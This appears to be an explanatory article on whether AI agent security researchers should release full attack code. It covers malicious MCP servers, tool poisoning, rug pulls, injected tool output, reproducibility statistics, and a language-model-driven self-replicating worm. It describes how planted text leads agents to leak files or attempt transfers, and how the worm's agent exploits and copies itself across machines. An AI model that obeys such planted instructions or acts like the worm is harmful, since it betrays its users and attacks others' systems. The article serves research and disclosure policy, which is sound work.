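# Releasing attack code in AI agent security research: full malicious servers or simplified listings

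## Malicious servers, code listings and what it takes to repeat an experiment

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching the web, reading files, running code or sending messages. It checks each result before taking the next step. Security researchers attack agents to find weaknesses before criminals do, then publish their findings. They have to decide how much of the attack code to release. If they release the whole program, other researchers can re-run the experiment and test defences on it, but someone may also use it to carry out the attack. A short excerpt in a paper carries less risk but usually does not run.

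Much of this research in 2025 and 2026 concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in late 2024. Hou, Zhao and colleagues write in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) that developers previously had to write a separate connection, with its own login and error handling, for every outside service.

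### How a host, a model and a server interact

The host is the application the user sees, such as a chat program or a code editor. It passes the conversation to a language model and connects to one or more MCP servers, which are programs that offer the model tools, data or ready-made prompts. According to the official specification (Model Context Protocol, *Architecture*, 2026), the host keeps the full conversation and controls permissions, while a server receives only the information it needs. A server may run on the user's computer or on the internet.

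Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), another part of the specification, gives the example of a weather server. The host requests the server's list of tools, and the server returns a name (`get_weather`), a description in plain English and a schema, which formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. When the user asks about the weather in New York, the host gives the model this text along with the question. The model picks the tool and fills in the city, the host sends the request, and the server runs its code and returns a line of text with the temperature. That text goes into the conversation, and the model either answers the user or calls another tool.

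Whoever writes a server writes both its tool descriptions and its code, and either can do harm. The model does not normally see the code. Zhao, Liu and colleagues point out in *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) that the model chooses a tool by its description and cannot check that description against what the tool does. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol wrote in a March 2026 post that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones an attacker has planted in a web page or an email. A sentence in a tool description can therefore change what the agent does even if the server's code is harmless. Song, Shen and colleagues add in *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) that the user sees only a simplified description while the model gets the full one, so people may approve a tool without seeing the text that changes the agent's behavior.

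Harmful code in a local server can work without any action by the model. The server runs with whatever privileges the user's system grants it, and its start-up code runs before the model processes any text.

### Classes of malicious server

Zhao and colleagues divide a server into six components and arrive at twelve categories of attack. Four broader classes are enough to follow most of the research.

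*Tool poisoning* places a harmful instruction in a tool's description. The model treats it as guidance and may disclose information the task did not require, or use another tool in a way the user never wanted. That tool can belong to a non-malicious server. MCP keeps servers from reading each other's data, but the same model can receive all their descriptions.

A server can also contain harmful code, either in a tool or in its startup routine. The tool may do what its description says and also copy private files. This is ordinary malware distributed as a server, and someone who reads the code has a fair chance of finding it.

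In harmful output attacks, the damage comes from what a tool returns. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking tool that books the flight, then returns text that leads the agent to reserve a particular hotel as well. The server's author is not always the attacker, since a legitimate server may fetch a web page where someone else has planted instructions.

A server can be harmless when the user installs it and turn malicious later. The security company Invariant Labs calls it a *rug pull* when a server changes its tool description after the user has approved it. MCP allows a server's tool list to change over time, and some common launch commands fetch a fresh copy of the package at every start, so the user may never notice the change. Rug pulls are awkward to document because the attack consists of two versions of a server and the moment one replaces the other.

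### What an exact re-run needs

The server is only part of the experiment. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write the state of an agent at step r as

S_r = (G, C_r, M_r, Tools_r, E_r)

where G is the user's goal, C_r the conversation so far, M_r the agent's memory and retrieved documents, Tools_r the tools on offer, and E_r the environment, such as files, web pages and the clock. The model turns this state into probabilities for the next piece of text, and a decoder picks from them, usually with some randomness. The output is then

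Y_r = D_λ(P_θ(· | S_r), R_r)

where P_θ stands for the model's probabilities, D_λ for the decoding procedure and its settings, and R_r for the state of the random number generator. If everything on the right-hand side stays fixed, and the numerical environment too, the output is the same every time. If one tool description changes by a few words, S_r is different and the probabilities may be as well.

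An invented and harmless server shows how much of this survives in print. A team builds a server for a city library, with one tool, and measures how often an agent uses it correctly. The paper contains this simplified listing:

```
tool opening_hours(branch):
    description: "Returns opening hours for a library branch ..."
    hours = look_up(branch)        # details omitted
    return hours
```

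The server in the experiment had a longer description: "Returns today's opening hours for one branch of the city library. Give the branch's full name. Hours may differ on public holidays."

| What a re-run needs | The library experiment | What the listing keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Server code | Complete program, including start-up code and `look_up` | The outline of one function |
| Tool description, word for word | Three sentences | A shortened first sentence |
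| Host and version | A particular release of a chat program, with its MCP version | Nothing |
| System prompt | The host's standing instructions to the model | Nothing |
| Model version | A dated version of one model | Nothing |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and, where available, random seed | Nothing |
| User task | "Can I return a book at Elm Street after six tonight?" | Nothing |
| Success criterion | The agent looks up the right branch and gives the right answer | Nothing |
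| Number of trials | 20, each in a new conversation | Nothing |

A paper's main text often gives some of the missing items in the table, typically the name of the host, the model family and the number of trials. But seven of the nine items are not part of the server, so a team could publish its complete server and still leave them out. Most of those seven would be of little use to an attacker.

These details can greatly change the results. When Zhao and colleagues gave one host another host's system prompt, the success rate of one attack fell from 100% to 6.7%. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) ran the same attacks on two dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and measured success rates of 4.63% and 16.11%. The software also matters for models that people run on their own machines. Attacks on CodeLlama 7b, compressed to 8-bit precision, succeeded 14.29% of the time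 in one setup and 63.27% in another. Yet Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024 and found that 53 did not identify the model precisely.

The protocol itself keeps changing. The November 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) gave each server one continuous session with the host. In July 2026 the project removed sessions and the opening handshake (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so some older servers need rewriting. It also deprecated sampling, a feature that lets a server request text from the user's model and is unrelated to the sampling settings above. The feature will keep working for at least twelve months. Some of the attacks that Zhao and colleagues list depend on it, and a team trying to repeat them in a few years may find no current host that supports it.

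Setting the model's temperature (which controls the randomness of its choices) to zero does not make runs identical either. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) describes one scenario in which an agent took a different number of steps in two runs at temperature zero. Totals over many trials vary less than single runs. In *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, the overall attack success rate (the share of trials in which the attack achieves its intended effect) stayed about the same over three runs. In 16 of the 30 categories the number of successes was identical across runs, and in 27 it varied by at most one.

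A re-run should aim for a similar success rate, and how similar depends on the number of trials. Five successes in five trials are compatible, at one-sided 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 55%. Fifteen in fifteen raise that lower bound to 82%. *Not an A11y* (2026), a study of agents that operate Android phones, used five trials per configuration and treats its rates as descriptive only. It also warns that apps left open and recent searches may have made later trials easier, so it is worth recording how each trial began. The number of trials can also be unclear. Song and colleagues mention thirty attempts in one place and ten repetitions per model in another, but some of their rates for single models, such as 3.33%, are impossible with ten.

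### Re-execution and reimplementation

In a re-execution, another team runs the original code. Getting similar numbers confirms that the code produces the reported result under those conditions, but not that it measures the right thing. A scoring script that wrongly counts refusals as successes will do so for everyone who runs it, although people who have the script can read it and find the mistake.

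In a reimplementation, another team writes its own code from the paper's description. Agreement is stronger evidence about the attack itself, because the effect appeared again despite a different programmer and probably different wording and settings. Disagreement is much harder to interpret. Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published method for detecting hate speech, using the original data and prompt template. The paper had named its model only as GPT-4, so they tried three versions from the GPT-4 line. The method caught 82% of hateful posts with the first, 41% with the second and 62% with the third. A team that tried only the second might have concluded that the original result was wrong.

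The more common words, "reproducible" and "replicable", are less clear. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many computing papers, swapped its definitions of the two in 2020. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is "reproduced" if an independent group obtains it with the authors' own artifacts (the code, data, configuration and logs behind a paper), and "replicated" if the group develops its own. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" in much the same way as ACM does now, but ties "replicability" to the collection of new data. The National Academies' distinction fits agent research badly, because running the authors' code on a hosted model generates new outputs each time and so partly meets both definitions.

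### Forms of release

At a minimum, authors can publish a description of the class of attack, its effect and the results. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which deals with attempts to get around a model's safety rules, lists items that a public report may include, such as total results, system versions, broad attack categories and sanitized examples. Readers can learn from this kind of description that a weakness exists, but they would have to work out much of the attack themselves to test it.

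A simplified listing adds an excerpt that shows how the attack works. When the harm is in code, researchers can remove the payload, the part that does the damage, and print the rest unchanged. But in tool poisoning, the same few sentences deliver the attack and do the harm, so shortening them at all changes the text the model receives.

Code that runs but has an inert payload is more complete still. In *Not an A11y*, most attacks count as successful if the agent discloses the phone's build number, which does no harm. *Whetstones* (2026), a study of malware that adapts to defences, announces a version of its attack generator that omits the harmful layer instead of disabling it, so users cannot switch it back on. However, an inert payload may distort the measurement, because a model that would refuse to send private files to a stranger may be willing to disclose a build number. The attack then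 looks more successful than it would be with a harmful payload.

Under restricted access, the authors place the complete artifact in a permanent deposit, and researchers can open it and rerun the experiment once someone approves their request. Somebody has to decide who qualifies and answer requests for years. Publishing the full code removes the need for approval, but the code is not much use without the other items in the table. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) sets a practical minimum for new studies: code with fixed versions of the software it depends on, the exact data or a script that regenerates it, and a record of the environment and random seeds.

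The details that let others check an attack can also help them carry it out. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) starts from the cybersecurity norm that full disclosure should include code, and counts 36% of its sample of papers on the security of language technology as functionally closed-source. Without the code, defenders have to rebuild an attack before they can test against it, and criminals may take advantage of the delay. *Automated Exploit and Security Test Generation* (2025), a review of 71 papers on software that writes attacks automatically, raises the opposite concern. A tool that produces complete attacks shows how serious a flaw is better than one that produces toy examples, but it could do severe damage if misused. Only five of the 71 papers mentioned misuse or other ethical concerns. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* suggests asking whether a release merely documents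 a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. This question is about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what attackers could already do.

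## Two studies that built malicious MCP servers

In 2025, two research teams had to decide whether to release their malicious servers in full. Song and colleagues put theirs on GitHub. Zhao and colleagues wrote that they would release theirs once their paper was accepted, but the code has not appeared. Both teams measured how often their attacks worked on AI agents, so we can compare how much of each team's results a reader can check.

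### A harmless server on three platforms

Song and colleagues tested the three steps of an attack in order, with a separate experiment for each. An attacker lists a server on a public platform, a user installs it, and the agent then does something harmful.

For the first, they wrote a server with a single weather tool. Its code looked like a disguised attack, but the function meant to do the damage was harmless, and they stated in the documentation that the server simulated malicious behavior. They submitted it to the directories Smithery.ai, MCP.so and Glama, which by June 2025 listed more than 7,000, 13,000 and 5,000 servers respectively. All three accepted it without a warning, and Glama labelled it "safe to use".

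The team concluded that the platforms lack strict checks. The documentation supports this, because it stated malicious intent and no platform reacted. The code is weaker evidence because it was harmless. Glama's label was therefore arguably correct, and even a very good scanner might have had nothing to report. The test doesn't show whether a server that really copied private files would have passed. A working payload could have shown this, but anyone browsing the platforms could have installed it. The team removed the server after the study.

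The paper prints part of this server's code, which is nearly enough to repeat the experiment. The result depended on how the platforms handled a submission, and another team could write a similar harmless server in about an hour. Even with the original code, that team would get a different result if the platforms had since changed their checks.

### Twenty people choose servers

For the second experiment, the team built an imitation platform with 13 servers, four of them malicious (one for each class of attack in the study). They recruited 20 people through university mailing lists, research institutes and personal recommendations. Most were developers, researchers or students, and 18 had some familiarity with MCP.

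Participants first chose servers for a travel-planning agent, without knowing that any were malicious. They picked 3.15 on average, and 15 of the 20 picked at least one malicious server. That 75% sounds alarming, but a person who chose three of the 13 at random would include a malicious one 71% of the time:

1 − (9/13 × 8/12 × 7/11) = 0.71

With four random choices, the figure is 82%. The comparison is rough because some servers are more useful to a travel planner than others. Still, the result suggests that people did not avoid the malicious servers, and it gives no sign that the disguises attracted them.

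The team then told participants that four of the 13 servers were malicious and asked them to find them. One person found all four and eight found none. Together they made 23 of a possible 80 correct identifications, an average of 1.15 each, while someone marking four servers at random would average 1.23. The paper does not report how many harmless servers participants wrongly marked, so it is hard to say whether they did better than guessing.

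Fourteen participants relied mainly on reading the source code, which helps more against harmful code than against a misleading tool description. When the team revealed the malicious servers and asked how each attack worked, nobody explained all four correctly. Participants with a security background explained an average of 1.7 attacks correctly, and the others 0.8. In interviews, nine people said they stopped reading warnings and permission requests closely after the first few uses.

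To repeat this study, another team would need all 13 servers, their descriptions and the platform that displayed them. An excerpt would not be enough, because the difficulty of the task depends on how well each malicious server blends in with the servers around it.

### Three attacks on five models

In the third experiment, the team attacked agents running on five language models. It tested tool poisoning, "puppet attacks" (in which one server's tool description changes how the agent uses another server's tools) and malicious external resources (in which a harmless server fetches a page containing planted instructions). It left out rug pulls, reasoning that once the server has changed, the attack works like tool poisoning and puppet attacks, which also use tool descriptions.

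The table gives the share of attempts in which the attack succeeded, followed by the share in which the model explicitly refused.

| Model | Tool poisoning | Puppet attack | External resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% / 10% | 77% / 23% | 87% / 13% |
| GPT-4o | 47% / 10% | 0% / 100% | 83% / 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% / 3% | 70% / 30% | 93% / 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10% / 13% | 23% / 77% | 53% / 13% |
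| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% / 3% | 90% / 10% | 90% / 10% |

The average success rate was about 66% and the average refusal rate was 22%, but refusal rates varied widely. GPT-4o, for example, refused every puppet attack but almost no tool poisoning attacks.

Song and colleagues argue that models better at using tools are easier to attack, and that Llama's low attack success rates come mainly from its poor use of tools. Their tool poisoning results fit this explanation, since 77% of the attempts on Llama ended in neither success nor refusal. But it doesn't explain the puppet attack results, where Llama refused 77% of attempts and every failed attempt was a refusal. Five models are also too few to establish a general link between skill with tools and vulnerability.

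### What the repository holds

The paper gives the address of its code as MCP-Security/MCP-Artifact. In May 2026 the material was on GitHub under the account shenyimings, in *MCP-Artifact*, and the account's name resembles that of Yiming Shen, one of the paper's two lead authors. The repository's introduction lists materials for all three experiments:

- the harmless upload servers, with screenshots and archived copies of their pages on the three platforms
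- the imitation platform, all 13 servers, the instructions, the participants' results and the interview transcripts
- working attack code for three tasks, each in three versions, one per attack class

In the attack tasks the agent reads a private file, gives a false weather report or attempts a small cryptocurrency transfer.

The introduction also helps clarify the number of trials. If the team ran each of the three tasks ten times, the paper's figures of 30 attempts and ten repetitions are both right. But shenyimings gives 20 tests for every combination of task, attack and model, which would make 60 attempts behind each rate in the table. The unrounded rates favour 30, because each is a multiple of 1/30. With 60 attempts, about half of the rates should not have been.

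The introduction lists no logs of individual trials, which would settle the matter, and no system prompts or sampling settings. It names five host programs, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, but doesn't match them to results, and the paper mentions only a widely used MCP client. A team that downloads everything can therefore run the attacks but has to guess the original test conditions.

A notice in the repository prohibits harmful use, but anyone can download the code. Releasing the tool poisoning code probably added little risk, because Invariant Labs' *mcp-injection-experiments* (2025), a small public collection of code for reproducing such attacks, had been on GitHub since April 6, 2025, about two months before the paper came out. The cryptocurrency task is harder to justify. The file-reading task targets a file set up for testing, whereas an attempted transfer is close to what a thief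 would want, and the paper could have made its argument without the cryptocurrency task.

### Twelve servers on three hosts

Zhao and colleagues built twelve servers, one for each category in their classification, and paid much closer attention to the host. They used Claude Desktop, the code editor Cursor, and a host they built with the open-source framework fast-agent. They tested five models in ten combinations of host and model, running each attack 15 times per combination and starting a new conversation each time. Cursor did not support some of the features under attack, so a few cells of their results are empty.

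Six of the twelve servers succeeded in every trial. Five of them carried the attack in program code or in the command that launches the server. The model has no chance to refuse such an attack, so these results reflect the behavior of the hosts, which ran whatever the user had installed. The sixth attacked through the text that a tool returns.

Success rates for the other attacks varied more. Poisoned tool descriptions succeeded in 89.3% of trials on average, instructions hidden in a server's data in 67.8%, and altered ready-made prompts in 46.7%. None of the hosts let a model choose data by itself, so the team tested misleading data labels separately and measured a 66.7% success rate. The twelfth server has no success rate because it targets a person, displaying a form that asks the user for unnecessary personal information.

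In a later study, *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built 114 malicious servers of their own. They also measured the attack success rate, but counted fewer kinds of harm as a success. Attacks placed directly in code or launch settings again succeeded every time, on two hosts and five models, so this result was reproduced without the earlier servers.

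The two studies got different results for attacks that rely on text. Both tested Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Desktop, but Zhao and colleagues measured a 100% success rate for harmful tool output, while Huang and colleagues measured between 0% and 13.3% for attacks that began in a tool's output. Huang and colleagues required real damage to the system, such as leaked data or deleted files, while the earlier study also counted cases in which the model passed harmful content on to the user. This difference may explain the whole gap, though the wording of the injected text or an update to Claude Desktop between the two studies could also have mattered. Someone with the 2025 server could run it under the stricter definition to check whether the gap remains.

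### One attack under two system prompts

The clearest case of missing detail in the 2025 study involves a poisoned tool description. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in every trial on the fast-agent host and in none on Cursor. To find out why, the team kept fast-agent but replaced its system prompt with Cursor's. The success rate fell to the 6.7% mentioned earlier, or one success in 15 trials.

| Host | System prompt | Successes in 15 trials | 95% interval |
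|---|---|---|---|
| fast-agent | fast-agent's default | 15 | 78–100% |
| fast-agent | Cursor's | 1 | 0.2–32% |
| Cursor | Cursor's | 0 | 0–22% |

The server was the same throughout, so even with a complete listing of its code, a reader cannot reproduce the 6.7% without Cursor's prompt. The paper prints the default prompt, which is one short sentence, but not Cursor's. The team took Cursor's prompt from a public collection of system prompts on GitHub, and a later copy might give a different result because companies revise their prompts. Archiving the version used in the experiment would help an attacker very little.

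Cursor's prompt did not protect every model. On Cursor, the same attack succeeded in all trials with Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, and in 93.3% of trials with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The low figure therefore applies to a specific combination of prompt and model, and a re-run has to match both.

The intervals show which true success rates are compatible with 15 trials. They come from the exact binomial method, which treats the trials as independent and leaves 2.5% in each tail. If the true rate is p, the chance of 15 successes in a row is p^15. The lower end of the interval is the rate at which this chance is 2.5%:

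p^15 = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/15) = 0.78

The upper end is 100%. (The bound of 82% given earlier for the same 15 successes is higher because it is one-sided and leaves the full 5% in one tail.)

For one success in 15, the lower end is the rate at which the chance of at least one success is 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which the chance of at most one is 2.5%:

1 − (1 − p)^15 = 0.025, so p = 0.0017

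(1 − p)^15 + 15p(1 − p)^14 = 0.025, so p = 0.32

Fifteen trials with each prompt are enough to show that the prompt matters. The attack succeeded in 16 of the 30 trials on fast-agent, and 15 of those successes came under the default prompt. If the prompt made no difference, the chance of that split would be about one in ten million. The trials give only a rough estimate of how often the attack works with Cursor's prompt. The observed rate was 6.7%, but the true rate could be anywhere from one in 500 to nearly one in three.

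The study's smaller differences are less certain. In Claude Desktop, the altered-prompt attack succeeded in 14 of 15 trials with Claude Sonnet 4 and 11 of 15 with Claude Opus 4. Zhao and colleagues see this as consistent with stronger safety training in Opus, but if the two models were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large would still appear about a third of the time. Roughly 60 trials per model would detect a true difference of that size four times out of five. Anyone who had the server could easily run them.

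The intervals also cover only random variation between runs of one server, because all 15 trials used the same poisoned description. A team that writes its own version from the paper is testing a different description, so its success rate could fall outside the interval even if neither team made a mistake.

### The promised code

Zhao and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that they would release the twelve servers and the program that generates more "upon acceptance". A table comparing the study with earlier work already lists its artifacts as available. In February 2026 the paper's preprint record still showed only the original September 29 version, with no note of acceptance or link to code. No published version or repository has been found since.

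They have not necessarily broken their promise to share the artifacts on acceptance, because the paper may not have been accepted yet. Authors have ordinary reasons to wait for acceptance, and some conferences would then require them to share. But readers have had the results since September 2025, and a table lists the artifacts as available when "available on acceptance" would have been accurate.

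### Servers, generator and test set

The study produced the twelve single servers, the generator, and 120 servers that the team made with the generator to test security scanners. The promise covers the twelve servers and the generator but does not mention the 120 test servers. The three differ in who needs them and in what an attacker could do with them, so one decision for all three makes little sense.

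The case for release is strongest for the twelve single servers. Other researchers could use them to check the disputed results on tool output, run more trials and test whether newer models resist the same text. Host developers could test a revised system prompt against the exact description that got past the old one.

The objection to releasing the twelve servers is that they work, several of them in every trial. This objection had some force in September 2025, although public code for tool poisoning already existed, but it has less now. Huang and colleagues state that their 114 servers are public, including some that leak data, install backdoors and act as ransomware. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, 2026) and Zong et al. (*MCP-SafetyBench*, 2026) have also published code for testing MCP agents against attacks. The twelve servers would mostly add attacks that the set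 of 114 leaves out, such as those through ready-made prompts.

The team could reduce the remaining risk by replacing any harmful code payload with a harmless one, such as code that writes a line to a test file. The success rate should stay the same, because the host runs the code either way. Tool descriptions and other text would have to stay word for word. But these texts are short, and a competent attacker could write similar ones, so withholding them hinders other researchers more than it protects users.

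The generator is a more difficult case. It combines parts from a stock of launch commands, start-up code, tools, data and prompts, and each result is a complete package that is ready to run. Zhao and colleagues calculate that ten tools and ten data resources are enough for over a million servers:

(2^10 − 1)^2 = 1,046,529

This counts every possible combination of tools and resources. It is a poor measure of how varied the attacks are, because the stock contains just 37 malicious parts. Two servers with the same malicious tool also count as different if one has an extra harmless tool. A scanner that recognized all 37 parts could catch every server the generator makes.

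An attacker could still use large numbers of servers, listing hundreds under different names and replacing each one that a platform removed. Releasing the program would save such an attacker enough effort to be worrying. But the team says that servers can be mass-produced at virtually no cost. If so, keeping the program private will not stop many attackers, since combining ready-made parts is simple programming. Defenders could then write such a program just as easily, so they do not need this one.

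The malicious parts took more skill to make than the program that combines them. Publishing the program with harmless sample parts and withholding the malicious ones would be reasonable. Readers could then check how the program builds servers and how the team drew its 120 servers. They could not use it to test a scanner, however, because a scanner is supposed to pass harmless servers. The harmless upload did not really test Glama's scanner for the same reason.

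Scanner makers therefore need the 120 test servers, ten for each category, with their payloads intact. Huang and colleagues report that only a handful of malicious MCP servers have been publicly disclosed. In Help Net Security's *When trusted AI connections turn hostile*, the lead author, Weibo Zhao, said the team knew of no security tool that covered all the attacks in its classification.

A scanner maker can see from the published results roughly where its tool fails. Invariant Labs' scanner, mcp-scan, mainly examines tool descriptions, and it found four of the 120 servers, all with poisoned descriptions. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which has a language model inspect the code, found all ten servers with malicious start-up code but only four of the ten with poisoned descriptions and two of the ten with harmful output. To improve its detection of poisoned descriptions, Tencent's developers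 would need to see the six that it missed.

A shared set would also give different scanners a common test. Huang and colleagues built a detector called Connor and tested it on data they had assembled themselves. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malicious servers found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 94.6%. Connor also found two malicious servers among 1,672 from public marketplaces. Detectors often do well on examples chosen by their makers, so 120 servers from a separate team would be a fairer test.

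Publishing the full servers has drawbacks besides misuse. Developers could tune their scanners to catch all 120 published servers and still miss new attacks. The servers are also dangerous to handle. mcp-scan has to launch a server to examine it, so malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes, and someone who tried this on an ordinary work computer could do real damage.

Restricted access suits the test set better than it suits the twelve servers. Most people who need the test set are scanner developers and researchers, and an administrator can identify them fairly easily and tell them how to isolate the files. The deposit should also include harmless servers. The team tested the scanners only on malicious ones, so a scanner that flagged every server would have scored 120 out of 120. The deposit should record the scanner versions and their reports as well, because AI-Infra-Guard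 relies on a language model and its results vary from run to run. At about 50 cents and ten minutes per server, scanning the whole set again would cost about $60 and take about 20 hours.

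## An AI worm and other attacks published without their full code

Restricted access would suit Zhao and colleagues' test set. In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues promised restricted access to something more dangerous, a worm (malware that copies itself from machine to machine without human help) steered by a language model. The team, supervised by Nicolas Papernot at the University of Toronto, published the results and part of the design in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* but withheld the code and the model's name.

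In the MCP studies the agent was the victim, but here it is the attacker. If the worm's code leaked, it could reach machines whose owners did nothing, unlike a malicious MCP server, which harms the people who install it.

### Fifteen runs on a vulnerable network

Older worms exploited flaws chosen in advance. WannaCry, which disrupted infrastructure in 150 countries in 2017, relied on a single flaw, and patching that flaw stopped it. In the new prototype, a language model examines each machine and picks an attack to suit it. The model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it on their own hardware, so no AI company could cut off the worm's access to it.

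Guan and colleagues built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers and simulated smart devices. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could connect to all the others, and none ran antivirus or other active defences. In each of 15 runs, the team started the worm on one attacking machine and let it spread for seven days. On average it gained administrator rights on 23.1 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. It took about five days to reach half the machines.

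These runs did not test the whole design. The worm is supposed to run its model on graphics processors (GPUs) in the machines it captures, which is why the team says each new infection costs the attacker nothing. But the team had only 30 GPUs, so in the main runs every copy of the worm used a model running on that shared pool. The team acknowledges that this may have made the spread look faster than a real attacker could manage. In a separate test, the worm set up the model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. The 95% interval is 50% to 84%, by the exact method used earlier for 15 trials.

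All 15 runs also used the same network, so they show how much the result varies from run to run, but not how the worm would do on a network with different flaws or some well-protected machines.

### What the team withheld

The team withheld the source code, the name of the model, most of the agent's tools and part of the "reasoning graph", its term for the arrangement of separate model calls the agent uses to reach a decision. The team says on the lab's website that it removed details that could materially help someone build similar malware. It also built the prototype without features for hiding or resisting removal.

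The team also explains on the website that it published because criminals and state hackers are probably doing similar work, and it thought keeping the findings from defenders would be unethical. Before publishing, it shared the findings with Canadian science, security and defence bodies and asked how to disclose them without helping attackers. It concluded that the benefits outweighed the dual-use risk (that research meant for defence also serves attackers).

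This is a good reason to publish the finding, but it does not settle how much detail to include. If state hackers are already building such worms, withholding the code does little to stop them. It does more to stop less skilled criminals, who could run a finished program but not write one.

The worm's code is also less likely to become harmless than ordinary attack code, which loses much of its value once people patch the flaw it exploits. The worm can use newly published information about flaws, and on three machines with flaws disclosed after the model's training, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Its most common failure was writing attack code that did not run. Someone with the 2026 program could make the worm more capable by switching to a newer model, which would probably make fewer such mistakes. Withholding the code seems right for now, but it will offer less protection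 over time because better models should make it easier for others to write a similar program from scratch.

The case for hiding the model's name is much weaker. Guan and colleagues argue that such agents are limited more by the design of the program around the model than by the model's ability. If they are right, an attacker lacks the program, and knowing the model's name would save only some trial and error. The paper already says that the model is open-weight, came out in 2025 and fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, so an attacker could try the best-known candidates one by one.

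Other researchers lose more when details are withheld. The team says its results challenge earlier evaluations that found language models not yet capable of serious cyberattacks. The results may differ because the worm has a better program or a better model than the ones the evaluators tried. The evaluators would have to test the same model to find out which.

### What readers can check

Readers can check whether the published numbers are consistent. The team counted 954 attempts to attack a machine across the 15 runs and followed each through three stages.

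| Stage | Attempts | Share of the previous stage | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack attempted | 954 | – | 100% |
| Found the planted flaw | 785 | 82% | 82% |
| Gained administrator rights | 346 | 44% | 36% |
| Started a copy of the worm | 306 | 88% | 32% |

The totals fit the averages:

346 / 15 = 23.1 machines and 306 / 15 = 20.4 machines

The comparison also shows some small errors in the paper. The text describes 44% as the success rate over all attempts, but that rate covers only attempts in which the agent had already found the flaw. The paper also says the worm gained administrator rights on 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of flaws identified. Dividing 23.1 by the network's 33 machines gives 70%. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, correctly described the 73.8% as about three-quarters of the machines the worm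 actively targeted. The 306 successful copies and 41 failed ones add up to 347, one more than the number of attempts that got that far.

None of this affects the main result. But agreement among the totals is weak evidence, since a mistake in how the team recorded successes would affect all of them. The next table lists what outsiders can and cannot check.

| Claim | What an outsider can do now | What a full check needs |
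|---|---|---|
| The planted flaws are of kinds found in real systems | Look up the flaws listed for each machine | Nothing more |
| The worm copied itself to 61.8% of the network | Compare the printed totals | Code, model and test network |
| An open model on one GPU was enough | Nothing direct | Model name and code |
| The worm can set up its model on a captured machine | Nothing direct | Code, model and a machine with a GPU |
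| The worm could not leave the lab | Read how the team isolated it | An outside inspection |

The worm rewrote its own code several times, so the team did not rely on the worm's logs alone. Separate programs checked each machine for signs of a break-in or a running copy of the worm, and the team reported only results on which the logs and these checks agreed. This makes a simple counting error less likely, although outsiders cannot inspect the logs or the checking programs.

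The team could publish some of this evidence without releasing the worm. A file listing when each machine was compromised in each run would let others recalculate every average and would be of almost no use to an attacker. The team could also publish a cryptographic hash of the code and logs, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the files. Researchers who later got access could then confirm that they had the version used for the paper.

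An outside team could also rerun the worm on the university's own isolated machines and take away only the results, which would test the headline figure without the code leaving the university. Guan and colleagues already recommend that independent reviewers examine the containment of such experiments, and the reviewers could rerun the worm on the same visit.

### Access since June

The team promised to release the test environment "upon publication" and to let qualified researchers request the code for defensive work. Like Zhao and colleagues' "upon acceptance", "upon publication" is ambiguous. The preprint has been public since June 2, 2026, but the team may mean a journal or conference version.

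The second promise depends on a vetting process that did not exist when the paper came out. The team says on its website that it is working with the university to establish one. iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* reported that the university had already set one up, but the team's own statement is better evidence. Since then, there has been no public sign that the process has opened or that anyone outside the team has received the code.

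The lab's answers about the code and the paper's discussion of access don't specify who qualifies for access, who decides or how long a decision takes. Anyone planning a project around this access would need to know that. The team gives defensive research as the purpose and says that recipients would have to agree to conditions. It also calls for community standards on what to withhold and how to share it, and suggests drawing on the reviews that biologists use for dangerous research. But it could have published its own provisional criteria without waiting for those standards.

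The phrase "defensive research" could also exclude a researcher who only wants to check whether the 61.8% holds up, though it would clearly cover a company building a detector. The terms should name replication as a valid purpose and allow the applicant to publish a negative result. At least one person on the panel should come from outside the university, because the university would be deciding who may check its own researchers' work.

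Papernot has asked AI companies for more openness. In a September interview, Pinto's *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models* (2026), Papernot complained that the public has to rely on "trust instead of proof" when these companies describe their systems. Papernot called for independent evaluations and suggested that universities run them in contained environments. Readers of the worm paper also have to rely largely on trust, and a similar evaluation would help them.

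It is also unclear how much defenders would gain from having the worm's code. The prototype does not try to hide and leaves consistent traces on the network. The team warns that the traces result from how it built the prototype and that a real attacker could avoid them. A detector that caught every copy of the prototype might therefore miss a worm built by criminals. Defenders could still use the code to study how quickly such a worm spreads and whether dividing a network into separate parts slows it down.

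### The critics and the missing comparison

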